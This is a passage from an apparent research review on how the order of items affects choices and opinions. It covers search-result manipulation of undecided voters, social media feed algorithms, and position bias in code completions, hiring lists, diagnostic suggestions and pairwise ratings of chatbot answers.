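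Van de Rijt found that mismatches between popularity and appeal in Music Lab had largely disappeared by the end and still seemed to be shrinking. Hashemi and colleagues repeated van de Rijt's 2022 test, which compares the first and second halves of each world's downloads. Between the halves, the average correlation between downloads and appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the sorted list. It rose in 15 of the 16 worlds.

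The argument for self-correction holds only if people can still easily find the unpopular option. An option low in a long list is harder to find, which may be why the sorted list improved less than the grid. When Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of the sorted list from 2,500 plays to 100,000, people found better songs, and downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 plays. But inequality also rose, to 0.69, and unpredictability fell only from 1.2 to 0.83 percentage points, so early luck still had a large influence on which of the good songs did best.

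## Whether ranking changes opinions: search results and feeds

Visitors to Music Lab could judge each song by listening to it, but a web page about a politician often argues for or against that person. If a search engine puts pages that favour one candidate at the top, people may read mostly those pages and come to prefer that candidate.

### Biased results and undecided voters

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) used five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters to test whether the ranking of search results changes opinions. For each of the first three, they recruited 102 people in San Diego and asked them to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the main candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Most participants knew little or nothing about either candidate.

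Participants read two short biographies, said whom they would vote for, and then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine that listed 30 real web pages, six to a screen. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last, a second saw the reverse, and a third saw a mixed order that favoured neither. Everyone could open any of the 30 pages. Afterwards, they chose a candidate again.

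In two of these experiments, the researchers disguised the bias by swapping one result near the top with one near the bottom. They repeated the experiment with the stronger disguise online, with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. For the last experiment, they recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 general election and showed them rankings that favoured one of three leading candidates, all of whom the participants knew well.

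| Experiment | People shown biased results | Chose the favoured candidate before searching | Chose the favoured candidate after searching | Vote manipulation power | Gain as a share of everyone shown biased results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 points |
| San Diego, fourth result swapped | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 points |
| San Diego, third result swapped | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 points |
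| United States, third result swapped | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 points |
| India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 points |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the order of the results clearly caused the shift. In the US experiment, 70 per cent of people chose Gillard after seeing results that favoured her, 54 per cent after seeing the mixed order, and 33 per cent after seeing results that favoured Abbott.

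In the US experiment, 91.4 per cent of participants showed no awareness of the bias, and in India 99.5 per cent showed none. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers wanted to avoid suggesting bias and so asked only whether anything about the search results had bothered people.

### What the vote measure counts

Epstein and Robertson report their results as *vote manipulation power*, or VMP:

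VMP = (*x*′ − *x*) / *x*

Here *x* is the number of people who chose the favoured candidate before searching, and *x*′ is the number who did so afterwards. In the US experiment, (961 − 701) / 701 is 37.1 per cent. This is the increase relative to the favoured candidates' initial support, not the share of undecided voters who changed their minds. The favoured candidates gained a net 260 supporters among 1,400 people, or 18.6 percentage points.

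VMP also depends on how many supporters a candidate starts with. If ten people in a hundred switch to a candidate, VMP is 20 per cent if the candidate had 50 supporters before the switch and 100 per cent if the candidate had only ten.

Later papers have blurred the distinction. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), from the same series of studies, the 2015 experiments showed that biased results can shift the preferences of 20 to 80 per cent of undecided voters. The 80 per cent figure was the VMP for one small group, moderate Republicans.

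The lower figure also needs care, because the experiment with real voters in a current election produced a VMP of only 10.6 per cent. Epstein and Robertson raised it to 19.8 per cent by leaving out 56 people who had reacted against the bias. The numbers match if all 56 supported the favoured candidate before searching and someone else afterwards, since removing them leaves a rise from 672 supporters to 805. Removing people because they turned against the favoured candidate would make almost any form of persuasion look stronger. The researchers justify this by arguing that a search company could predict who would react badly and show those people different results, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone can predict this.

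### From one search to an election

Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that biased search results could overturn in a two-candidate race by multiplying the share of voters who are online, the share of online voters who are undecided, and VMP. If 80 per cent of voters are online, 10 per cent of those are undecided and VMP is 25 per cent, that margin is 2 per cent.

Among 1,000 voters, 80 would then be both online and undecided. If they start out evenly split, a 25 per cent gain takes the favoured candidate from 40 votes to 50 and leaves the opponent with 30. The margin changes by 20 votes, which is 2 per cent of 1,000. With the 10.6 per cent from India instead of 25, the formula gives a change of at most 0.85 per cent.

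The formula assumes that every undecided voter online looks up the candidates on the biased search engine, and that the new preference lasts until election day. Participants answered minutes after reading, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect may have been temporary. The mock search engine also did not have to compete with news, friends or the other side's campaign while people used it.

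Participants in the American experiments also had little prior knowledge that could counter what they read. Even among them, VMP was lower for people who said they knew the candidates well (19.3 per cent) than for those who did not (38.7 per cent).

A real campaign would also give a search engine many chances to influence the same voter. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) argues that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces larger and larger shifts. But in Wang and Liu's *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), 1,321 people searched three times for pages on a debated topic, such as school uniforms, and most of the change in their attitudes came during the first search. The three searches took place in one short session, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of weeks of biased results.

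Real search results may also be less one-sided than the experimental lists, which could show six results in a row for the same candidate. For *Bias or Balance?*, Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski (2026) collected the top ten results from Google and Bing in Germany for 38 policy questions before the 2024 European election. Student judges rated most of the pages neutral. Pages that took a side agreed more often with left-leaning parties than with right-leaning ones. However, the judges often disagreed with each other, and voters who type slanted queries may see more slanted results.

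### Warnings and alternating results

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested whether warnings reduce the effect. They recruited 3,600 people online, mostly Americans, shortly before Britain's 2015 election and asked them to choose between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. A third saw no warning, a third saw a banner saying which candidate the ranking favoured, and a third saw the banner plus a label beside each result showing whom that page favoured.

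VMP was 39.0 per cent without a warning, 22.1 per cent with the banner, and 13.8 per cent with the banner and labels. The labels led people to open more of the lower-ranked pages, especially from the sixteenth result onward, where the list switched from one candidate to the other. The warnings therefore probably worked partly by changing what people read, as well as by making them more sceptical of it.

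People who noticed the bias without a warning had no such protection. Among those who saw no warning, VMP was 67.9 per cent for people who mentioned the bias and 36.8 per cent for the rest. Epstein and Robertson had found a similar gap and suggested that people trust search engines so much that they take a lopsided ranking as evidence that the favoured candidate is better. But the researchers did not assign people to notice the bias, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as reading more attentively.

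Epstein and colleagues conclude that only alternating between pages for each candidate eliminated the effect completely. They compare this to equal-time rules that some countries apply to broadcasters. The evidence comes from the control groups, who saw an alternating list from the start.

A list that favours neither candidate almost by definition doesn't push people towards a favoured one, but it may still change their opinions. In the earlier US experiment, Gillard's support in the control group rose from 333 to 377 out of 700, perhaps because the pages in her favour were more persuasive.

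### The order of pages or the mix people read

A ranking can change someone's opinion by determining which pages they read, or by making them give more weight to the pages at the top. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) calls the first an exposure effect and the second an order effect.

In an invented example, a search on whether a town should close its centre to cars returns ten pages, five for the plan and five against. One version puts the five supporting pages first, and another puts the five opposing pages first. A reader who opens only the top three results sees three arguments for the plan in the first version and three against it in the second. Even if that reader ignores rank when judging the pages and gives each one equal weight, they could reach opposite conclusions from the two lists, because rank determines which three pages they read.

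A reader who opens all ten pages sees the same arguments in both versions. If that reader's opinion still depends on the version, the cause must be the order of the arguments or extra trust in the pages near the top. Order had such an effect in Asch's experiment.

The 2015 experiments can't separate the two effects. The mock search engine offered everyone the same 30 pages, but the US participants spent only about five minutes on it, mostly on the first screen, where at least five of the six results favoured one candidate. In a later version, reported in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), people opened about four results on average, and VMP was 44.1 per cent. Most participants were therefore like the reader who opens three pages.

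Draws and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of order by balancing the first page of search results. They analysed data from 364 people with mild opinions on one of five topics, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Each person saw ten results, five on each side, and had to spend at least two minutes on them. One group saw the two sides well mixed, another saw a moderately biased order, and a third saw all five results for one side above all five for the other. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

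After searching, 70 per cent of participants gave a different answer on the seven-point attitude scale. The average change was about one point, and it did not differ significantly between the three groups. In a further analysis, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if the order made no difference as if it did. Draws and colleagues conclude that order effects probably don't explain the search engine manipulation effect.

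However, their main test measured how far people's opinions moved and ignored the direction. If four readers each move one point, two towards supporting zoos and two towards opposing them, the average distance is one point. The average is the same if a biased list moves all four one point in the same direction, so the test would miss the effect.

The researchers also reported the direction of change, in an analysis they had not planned in advance:

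| Order of the ten results | Supporting pages as a share of those opened: supporting side favoured | Supporting pages as a share of those opened: opposing side favoured | Average attitude change: supporting side favoured | Average attitude change: opposing side favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 53% | 49% | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Moderately biased | 66% | 44% | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| One side entirely on top | 74% | 32% | +0.50 | −0.17 |

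When one side had the top five places, people opened mostly that side's pages, and their attitudes ended up 0.67 points apart on average. The chance of seeing a gap this large if the order had no influence was about 1 per cent. This was one of several unplanned comparisons, so it needs repeating. If a repeat finds the same gap, rank did change opinions in this experiment, even though the planned test did not detect an effect.

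The change seems to have come from which pages people opened. They opened only 2.3 pages on average, and those who opened a higher share of supporting pages tended to become more supportive. Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers of pages from each side, which side was on top made no detectable difference. This is the closest the experiment came to testing order alone, but 77 people are too few to rule out a small effect, and they may not have been typical because they chose which pages to open.

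### What later experiments add

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) applied the 2015 design to three non-election topics, with 1,137 people who said they had no strong views. The number of people choosing the side the results favoured rose by 25.0 per cent for whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9 per cent for fracking, and 17.8 per cent for whether people are born gay.

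In the experiment on artificial intelligence, the favoured side went from 124 to 155 supporters among 246 people, a gain of 12.6 percentage points. The effect is therefore not limited to elections. But these lists again ran from one extreme to the other over five screens, so the experiment doesn't settle whether order or exposure changed people's opinions. The research also came from Epstein's own institute, which ran the first two of the three experiments in 2016.

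Wang and Liu addressed the question more directly. Some of their lists had both viewpoints in the top six results but put one side first, while in others the top six all took the same side. Participants had to open at least three results per search, which limited how narrowly they could read. Both the ranking and participants' existing views affected how many results they opened and how far down the list they went. The timing of biased lists within the session affected the direction of attitude change mainly among people who described themselves as less open to opposing views.

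There is also some evidence that rankings sway people partly because people trust them. In testimony to the US Senate, Epstein (2023) describes an experiment in which people first looked up simple facts on a search engine that put the correct answer at a random position in the results. Politically biased results then had less influence on them. Epstein argues that people learn from everyday searches to believe the top result, because it usually answers simple questions correctly.

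This resembles the learned preference for the top in Fong and colleagues' experiments. But people who have learned that the answer could be anywhere may read further down a list. Less trust in rank would then change their opinions by changing which pages they read. To show that rank makes a page more convincing, researchers would need to have people read the same pages and vary only the rank shown for each.

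### Feeds ordered for engagement

A social media feed is a ranked output that few people read to the end. Suppose an app has 500 posts ready for someone who will see only 40. If the app moves a post from fifth to thirtieth place, this person sees it later, but if it moves the post to three-hundredth, they never see it. Nearly every change to a feed's ranking alters both the order of posts and which ones people see, so it combines the effect of position with the effect of seeing different posts.

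The largest experiment of this kind compared feeds ranked by Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms with feeds that showed the newest posts first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform to one of the two feeds for three months around the 2020 US election.

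People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw a higher share of political posts and of posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The researchers found no significant change in political polarisation or political knowledge.

Position may still influence opinions despite this result, because the chronological feed changed several things at once and their effects may have cancelled out. Less time on the platform, for example, could reduce the influence of everything on it. Three months may also be too short to change long-held views, particularly during an election campaign that reached people in many other ways.

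Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter, now X, by asking users about posts from the top of their engagement-ranked feed and posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm favoured posts that expressed anger and hostility towards political opponents, and users said such posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. The audit measured reactions to individual posts, so it can't show whether those reactions lasted.

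Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers as they browsed over ten days. Their software used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then showed some people more of these posts and others fewer.

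People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt colder, each by about two points on a 100-point scale. Neither change significantly affected how often people reposted or liked posts. The shift in feelings was small but appeared within days, perhaps because the experiment changed only the kind of post most likely to affect those feelings. The software re-ranked posts, but the researchers attribute the effect to exposure.

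Exposure may also explain why a ranking can keep affecting people after it is removed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more active and moved towards conservative positions on some current issues. Users who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not move back.

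The algorithm had shown people more conservative posts and led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after their feed became chronological. Someone who had used the algorithmic feed for years would therefore still see many of the accounts it had introduced. An experiment that switched the algorithm off for only a few weeks, as the Facebook and Instagram experiment did, could miss much of its influence.

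An experiment can isolate the effect of position only if everyone reads the same items. Sergaš, Tkalčič and Ferwerda (2026) did this in *Evaluating Depolarization-Oriented News Ranking Strategies Using LLM-Generated Articles*. Their five articles on American gun laws, written by the language model GPT-4, ranged from strong support for gun ownership to strong support for gun control. They varied only the order of the articles and used short questions to check that people had understood each one.

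None of the seven orders produced a detectable change in participants' views on gun laws or their feelings about either side. This is only weak support for the idea that order matters mainly by influencing what people read, because the analysis covered 90 people in groups of 1 to 29, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

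## Logs and experiments from AI tools that offer several suggestions

A good link on a page of search results can lose clicks because users don't scroll down to it. Many AI tools show only two or three suggestions at a time, all in view, to someone who can judge them immediately. If position affected choices only because people miss lower items, it would hardly matter in such a short list.

### Two code completions in random order

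Copilot Arena, a free add-on for the code editor Visual Studio Code, showed programmers two suggestions for the next piece of code, one above the other, each from a different AI model. Tab inserted the top suggestion, and Shift+Tab inserted the lower one. Programmers who wanted neither kept typing. The software ordered the suggestions randomly and waited until both were ready before showing them, so that a model gained no advantage from responding faster.

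Arena, an organisation that ranks AI models by users' votes, reported in November 2024 that 833 people had made more than 10,000 choices among suggested completions. Of the completions they accepted, 82 per cent were the one shown at the top. The median choice took 7 seconds.

Because the order was random, the share would have been about 50 per cent if position had no effect. The programmers were working on their own code and had to deal with the results of whatever they inserted, unlike people who judge two answers for a study.

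Arena gave separate figures for two of its nine models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini Flash from Google:

| | Accepted when on top | Accepted when below | Average of both places | Difference between places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% | 55.1% | 63.3 points |
| Gemini Flash | 85.0% | 12.8% | 48.9% | 72.2 points |
| Difference between models | 1.7 points | 10.6 points | about 6 points | |

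Moving a completion from the lower place to the top therefore made at least ten times as much difference as replacing Gemini with Claude.

That comparison depends on how different the completions were. Arena used nine of the best models available, and two strong models may write nearly the same line of code. The software removed exact duplicates but had no button for rating two completions equally good. A programmer who sees two nearly identical completions loses nothing by taking the top one. The 82 per cent is therefore good evidence that programmers often choose between similar completions by position, but it doesn't measure how often they insert clearly worse code.

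The difference in quality showed mainly in the lower position. If the choices were spread evenly, each model appeared about 1,100 times in each position, so Claude's 1.7-point lead in the top position could easily be due to chance, but its 10.6-point lead in the lower one is much too large for that. Arena found the pattern surprising and had not yet explained it. It gave the two models only as an example, and other pairs may show less contrast.

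### Converting 82 per cent into odds

Copilot Arena ranked its models with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns the results of many pairwise comparisons into a strength score for each competitor. If β(*i*) is the strength of model *i*, then

odds that *i* beats *j* = e^(β(*i*) − β(*j*))

Two equally strong models have odds of 1 to 1. This formula ignores position, but we can include it by adding an order term, δ:

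odds that *i*, on top, beats *j*, below = e^δ × e^(β(*i*) − β(*j*))

When the models are equally strong, the odds of the upper suggestion being chosen are e^δ. A share of 82 per cent means odds of 82 to 18, or about 4.6 to 1, which makes δ about 1.5. A model in the lower place would have an even chance only if it were good enough to win at odds of about 4.6 to 1 when position made no difference.

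Suppose one model would win two comparisons out of three without a position effect, odds of 2 to 1. When its answer appears on top, its odds rise to 9.1 to 1 and it wins 90 per cent of the time. When its answer appears below, its odds fall to 0.44 to 1 and it wins 31 per cent. With random order, it wins 60 per cent on average instead of 67. Random order is fair to both models, but it understates the better one's advantage.

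*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger set of 11,604 choices by 1,642 people, who took the top completion 86 per cent of the time, or odds of about 6 to 1. Its ranking of ten models has no term for order, so the gaps between models are too small for the reason just described. The best and worst models' scores differ by 0.22, which gives odds of 1.25 to 1 in favour of the best. Correcting for the missing term roughly doubles that difference and raises the odds to about 1.6 to 1. By this estimate, people would still choose the worst model's completion over the best model's about 80 per cent of the time if the worst model's was on top.

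A single order term doesn't fit Claude and Gemini well. Claude's odds of acceptance were 1.15 times Gemini's in the top position and 2.1 times Gemini's in the lower one. The formula predicts the same ratio in both positions if the two models faced similar opponents.

### One key or two

The top completion was easier to accept because it took one keypress and the lower one took two. Programmers were also used to pressing Tab, since ordinary coding assistants show one suggestion at a time. They may also have read the top completion first and accepted it if it was good enough, as in the cascade model.

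Chi and colleagues used decision times to check whether people were pressing Tab by reflex. The median was 6 seconds for the top completion and 9 seconds for the lower one, so they concluded that accepting the top one was not automatic. But 6 seconds is also long enough to read both completions, see little difference and press the easier key.

People who chose the lower of the two completions took longer when the two were more alike, as we would expect if they were comparing them. Those who chose the top one did not take longer, so many of them probably accepted it without comparing it closely with the second.

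The figures for Claude and Gemini look as if programmers accepted almost any plausible completion on top and switched only when the lower one was unusually good, though two models are too few to establish that. Neither explanation fits the figures in its simplest form. If some programmers always pressed Tab and the rest compared the completions fairly, Claude would lead by the same number of points in both positions. If programmers took the first acceptable completion, Claude's advantage in odds should be at least as large on top as below.

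Trust in the order is a less likely cause. After each choice, the software showed which models had written the two completions, so regular users could have learned that the better models were not always on top. But the researchers inferred users' reasons from their choices and timing, and did not report asking users what they believed about the order.

An experiment could separate the effect of the keys from that of reading order by swapping the keys for half the programmers, so that Tab inserts the lower completion and Shift+Tab inserts the top one. Those programmers should mostly choose the lower completion if the easier key causes the effect, and the top one if reading order does. Another group could use two unfamiliar keys that are equally easy to press, to remove the habit of pressing Tab. An eye tracker would show whether people who accepted the top completion had read the other one.

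The 82 and 86 per cent also cover only accepted completions. They leave out programmers who read both completions and rejected both, and who may have paid equal attention to each. Anyone who uses the choices to measure quality will also be measuring the effect of position. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used some of these choices to test language models as judges of code, so a model could be marked wrong for disagreeing with a choice that a programmer made because of position.

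### Email replies in the software's own order

Most tools put their best guess first, which makes their logs harder to interpret. Google's Smart Reply, an early example, offered users of the Inbox email app three short replies to an incoming message. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) reports that the tool helped with 10 per cent of the replies people sent from phones. Of the suggestions people used, 45 per cent were in first place, 35 per cent in second and 20 per cent in third.

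The software scored possible replies by how likely they were and listed the highest first, skipping any that meant the same as an earlier one. If the first two included a yes and none of the three suggestions was a no, it replaced the third with a no. For a message asking whether someone could join a meeting the next day, it suggested "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and an apology for not being able to come.

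Someone who can't attend will want the apology wherever it appears. The third reply may therefore have been less popular because fewer people wanted to refuse, because the software had rated it a less likely answer, or because it was last. The percentages don't separate these causes.

Kannan and colleagues took the 20 per cent as evidence that offering varied replies was crucial. They had better evidence from a test that turned off the variety rules and showed the three highest-scoring replies. The share of people who used a suggestion fell by about 7.5 per cent in relative terms. The content of the list therefore affected whether people used it at all, which a comparison of the three positions can't show.

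*The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (2021) found a similar decline down the list. In its experiment, 156 people each wrote four emails, with zero, one, three or six suggested phrases shown at a time. In lists of three, they selected 7.3 per cent of the phrases in first place, 5.6 per cent in second and 4.0 per cent in third. These were 43, 33 and 24 per cent of all selections from lists of three, close to the figures for Smart Reply. In lists of six, the share of phrases selected fell from 5.8 per cent in first place to 1.6 per cent in the last two.

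This experiment varied the number of phrases but not the position of a given phrase, so some of the decline may again come from better suggestions near the top. People seemed to read beyond the first phrase, since they took an average of 2.4 seconds to accept a single suggestion, 4.0 seconds to choose from three and 5.5 seconds to choose from six. They also edited about a fifth of the phrases they accepted, and being able to fix a phrase afterwards gives people less reason to pass over an early one that is nearly right.

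*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports data from a platform for short-term jobs, where users were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the sixteenth recommendation as a favourite than the first. The platform had not randomised the order within its lists, so the study describes this difference without treating it as a measure of the position effect.

### Job candidates in three orders

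*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) reports a hiring experiment that did vary the order of candidates. In it, 1,079 online workers acted as employers. Each saw three lists of ten candidates, for help with shopping, event staffing and moving house, and picked four people from each list in order of preference. The profiles came from the freelancing site TaskRabbit and showed completed tasks, positive reviews and reliability. Each list fitted on one screen without scrolling.

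Each list had seven men and three women, and the same ten people appeared in every order. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's order, where the women were mostly in the lower half. Others saw a random order, and a third group saw a balanced order with the women in second, fourth and sixth place.

| Job | Women among first choices: TaskRabbit's order | Women among first choices: random order | Women among first choices: balanced order | Women among all four choices: TaskRabbit's order | Women among all four choices: random order | Women among all four choices: balanced order |
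|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving house | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The order of the candidates had a large effect on whom people chose first and a smaller one on which four they selected. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, so that men were in the minority, the balanced order raised men's share of first choices by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with TaskRabbit's order. Moving up the list therefore helped whichever group had been near the bottom.

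Sühr and colleagues also estimated the effect of rank while allowing for gender and profile details. Their estimates imply that a candidate's odds of being someone's first choice were about nine times as high in first place as in tenth, while the odds of being among the four people chosen were only about twice as high. Choosing four people out of ten means going further down the list, which gives lower-ranked candidates a better chance.

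A strong profile could partly make up for a low place. In one list, the candidate with the most completed tasks was a woman whom TaskRabbit had ranked sixth. For a shopping job, women on that list got 48 per cent of first choices in TaskRabbit's order and 54 per cent in the balanced order, where she was second. For moving house, switching to the balanced order raised women's share from 25 to 61 per cent. These figures are rough because only about 60 people saw each combination of list, job and order.

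The experiment gave participants a good reason to follow the order. The researchers told them that an algorithm had analysed each candidate's full résumé, which they couldn't see, and had ranked the candidates partly by how likely they were to do the job successfully. The researchers would have needed another group who knew that the order was random, as in Fong and colleagues' experiment, to separate trust in the ranking from the habit of reading downwards. Some participants deliberately went against the ranking, and one reason given for picking from the bottom was to "give inexperienced candidates a chance".

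The participants were not professional recruiters, who may behave differently. *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that recruiters look further down lists than ordinary searchers do, though position still influences them. The paper's own shortlisting experiment, also with online participants, varied the list length, the number of people to pick and how much the candidates differed in suitability.

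Fabris and colleagues found that giving European and non-European candidates equal visibility did not necessarily lead to balanced shortlists. They estimated visibility with a formula that assumes attention falls at a fixed rate down the list, much as in the examination model. People choosing a candidate also respond to names, experience and the demands of the task, so knowing where they are likely to look is not enough to predict whom they will pick.

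The researchers also interviewed 12 professional recruiters, but interviews can't measure the effect of order. A field test on LinkedIn changed the order of candidates for real users. According to Sühr and colleagues, it measured the effect on business results, not whether hiring became more equal. No published experiment seems to have shown professional recruiters the same AI-ranked candidates in different orders and recorded whom they hired.

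### Ranked diagnoses, drafts and images

A doctor who uses diagnostic software may also see a ranked list. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses by Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. Each physician read 16 written cases and had two minutes per case to name up to three likely diagnoses. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw the AI's ten suggested diagnoses for each case.

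Among physicians who saw the AI's list, 70.2 per cent of diagnoses matched one of its suggestions, compared with 55.1 per cent among those who did not see it. The list contained the correct diagnosis in eight of the 16 cases. In the other eight, 56 per cent of the diagnoses from physicians who saw the list matched one of its wrong suggestions.

The list influenced the physicians' first diagnosis less than their second and third. The share that matched the list rose by about 10 percentage points for the diagnosis they considered most likely, 18 for the second and 19 for the third. Most of the more experienced physicians said they had formed their own opinion before checking the list, while most of the interns had looked at it straight after reading the case. The effect was smaller, and not statistically significant, among physicians who said they didn't trust the software, but that group was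 very small.

All the physicians with a list saw it in the AI's own order, so neither this analysis nor the trial's main report, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, can show whether a suggestion in first place had more influence than one in tenth. No published trial seems to have tested this with clinicians. Researchers could give every physician the same ten diagnoses but put the correct one second for half of them and eighth for the rest, much as Guan and Cutrell did with search results. The result would matter most for physicians who only have time to investigate a few possibilities.

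There also seems to be no randomised study of how order affects which draft of a text, or which generated image in a grid, people choose. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) varied the order of images, but an AI model made the choice. The model picked the first image 45 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent expected by chance. People may not share that preference, because they can see a whole grid at once.

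## People and models as judges of two AI answers

The programmers in Copilot Arena chose between completions as a by-product of their work. In a *pairwise comparison*, a judge's only task is to say which of two answers to the same question is better, so any effect of the answers' order is position bias. The answers usually come without names or scores, so a judge has less reason than a shopper to take the order as a sign of quality.

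### From votes to leaderboards and training

Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank AI models by large numbers of these votes. Companies also use pairwise comparisons to train chatbots to give answers that people like. They first train a *reward model*, which gives an answer a score. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe a standard method, which adjusts the reward model to make this quantity small across many pairs:

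loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

Here *r* is the score, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the answer the person chose scores well above the other. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't learn to prefer an answer because it was shown first. But if raters lean towards the first answer and one chatbot's answers are always shown first, the reward model learns to reward that chatbot's style, and any chatbot trained with it learns to write in that style.

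### Random and fixed order

In an invented example, 60 per cent of people who judge by content prefer the chatbot Birch to the chatbot Alder. A fifth of all votes go to whichever answer comes first, regardless of content.

| | Votes for Alder | Votes for Birch |
|---|---|---|
| No position effect | 40% | 60% |
| Alder always first | 52% | 48% |
| Birch always first | 32% | 68% |
| Random order | 42% | 58% |

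If Alder's answer always comes first, Alder wins despite being the worse chatbot. Randomizing the order puts Birch ahead again, but its margin over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 8. The number of votes needed to distinguish a margin from chance is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so the leaderboard needs about 1.6 times as many votes. If order decided half of the votes, the margin would be 5 points and the leaderboard would need four times as many.

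A fixed order can also spoil a test of software that judges answers. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a program that read two chatbot replies together and gave a positive score if it favoured the first. In the test, the reply that people had chosen always came first, and the program picked it 95.2 per cent of the time. A later check compared its score with the chosen reply first, *s*(*c*, *r*), and its score with the rejected reply first, *s*(*r*, *c*):

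content part = ½ [*s*(*c*, *r*) − *s*(*r*, *c*)]

order part = ½ [*s*(*c*, *r*) + *s*(*r*, *c*)]

The part of the score due to order was on average 1.5 times as large as the part due to content, and it favoured the first reply by an average of 1.26. If the correct reply comes first but the content part slightly favours the wrong one, at −0.5, adding 1.26 gives a score of +0.76, which the fixed-order test counts as correct. In training, where the order was random, the program was right only 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

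### Order effects among human raters

Measured position effects are small when people have to consider every answer. In an experiment reported in *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people talked to four chatbots at once, in four randomly ordered panels. They talked for at least two minutes, with instructions to speak to each chatbot enough to form an opinion, and then ranked all four. The chatbot in the last panel came top in 28.6 per cent of the rankings, compared with 23.2 to 24.1 per cent for each of the other panels. If position had no effect, each share would be about 25 per cent.

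The choice of chatbot mattered more than its panel position. Moving from the first panel to the last multiplied a chatbot's odds of coming top by 1.19. The best of the four chatbots, which the researchers had trained on people's individual preferences, was about 1.7 times as likely to come top as the untrained version. The last panel's advantage may not be a recency effect, because people could talk to the chatbots in any order.

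Wang and colleagues found that paid annotators also favoured one position only slightly. Three to five annotators rated both answers in each pair for helpfulness and other qualities, then each had to choose one, with no option of a tie. The second answer won in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. In the rest, the annotators' preferences cancelled out.

Nobody swapped the order of these answers, so the gap may not come from order. Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The helpfulness ratings fit that explanation, since the second answer was rated higher in 39.3 per cent of tasks and the first in 33.9 per cent, almost the same gap. But the annotators saw both answers together when rating them, so order could have influenced the ratings too.

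Both results are far from the 86 per cent of accepted completions that came from the top place in Copilot Arena. A rater who must score both answers is expected to read both, though some may not. A programmer can stop at the first acceptable completion, but the top one was also easier to accept. Researchers could isolate the effect of having to read both by showing everyone the same pairs and requiring only half the raters to score each answer before choosing.

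Voters on a public chatbot leaderboard fall somewhere between the two. They can see both answers but don't have to read to the end, and chatbot answers are long. In the samples Mittal and colleagues used to compare developers with AI judges, the median chat reply about programming was about 50 times as long as the median code completion.

Shuffling the answers again before analysing stored votes can hide an order effect. In the data for *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people's preferred answer was in second place almost exactly half the time. That split results from the shuffling, so it isn't evidence of how people respond to order.

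### Language models as judges

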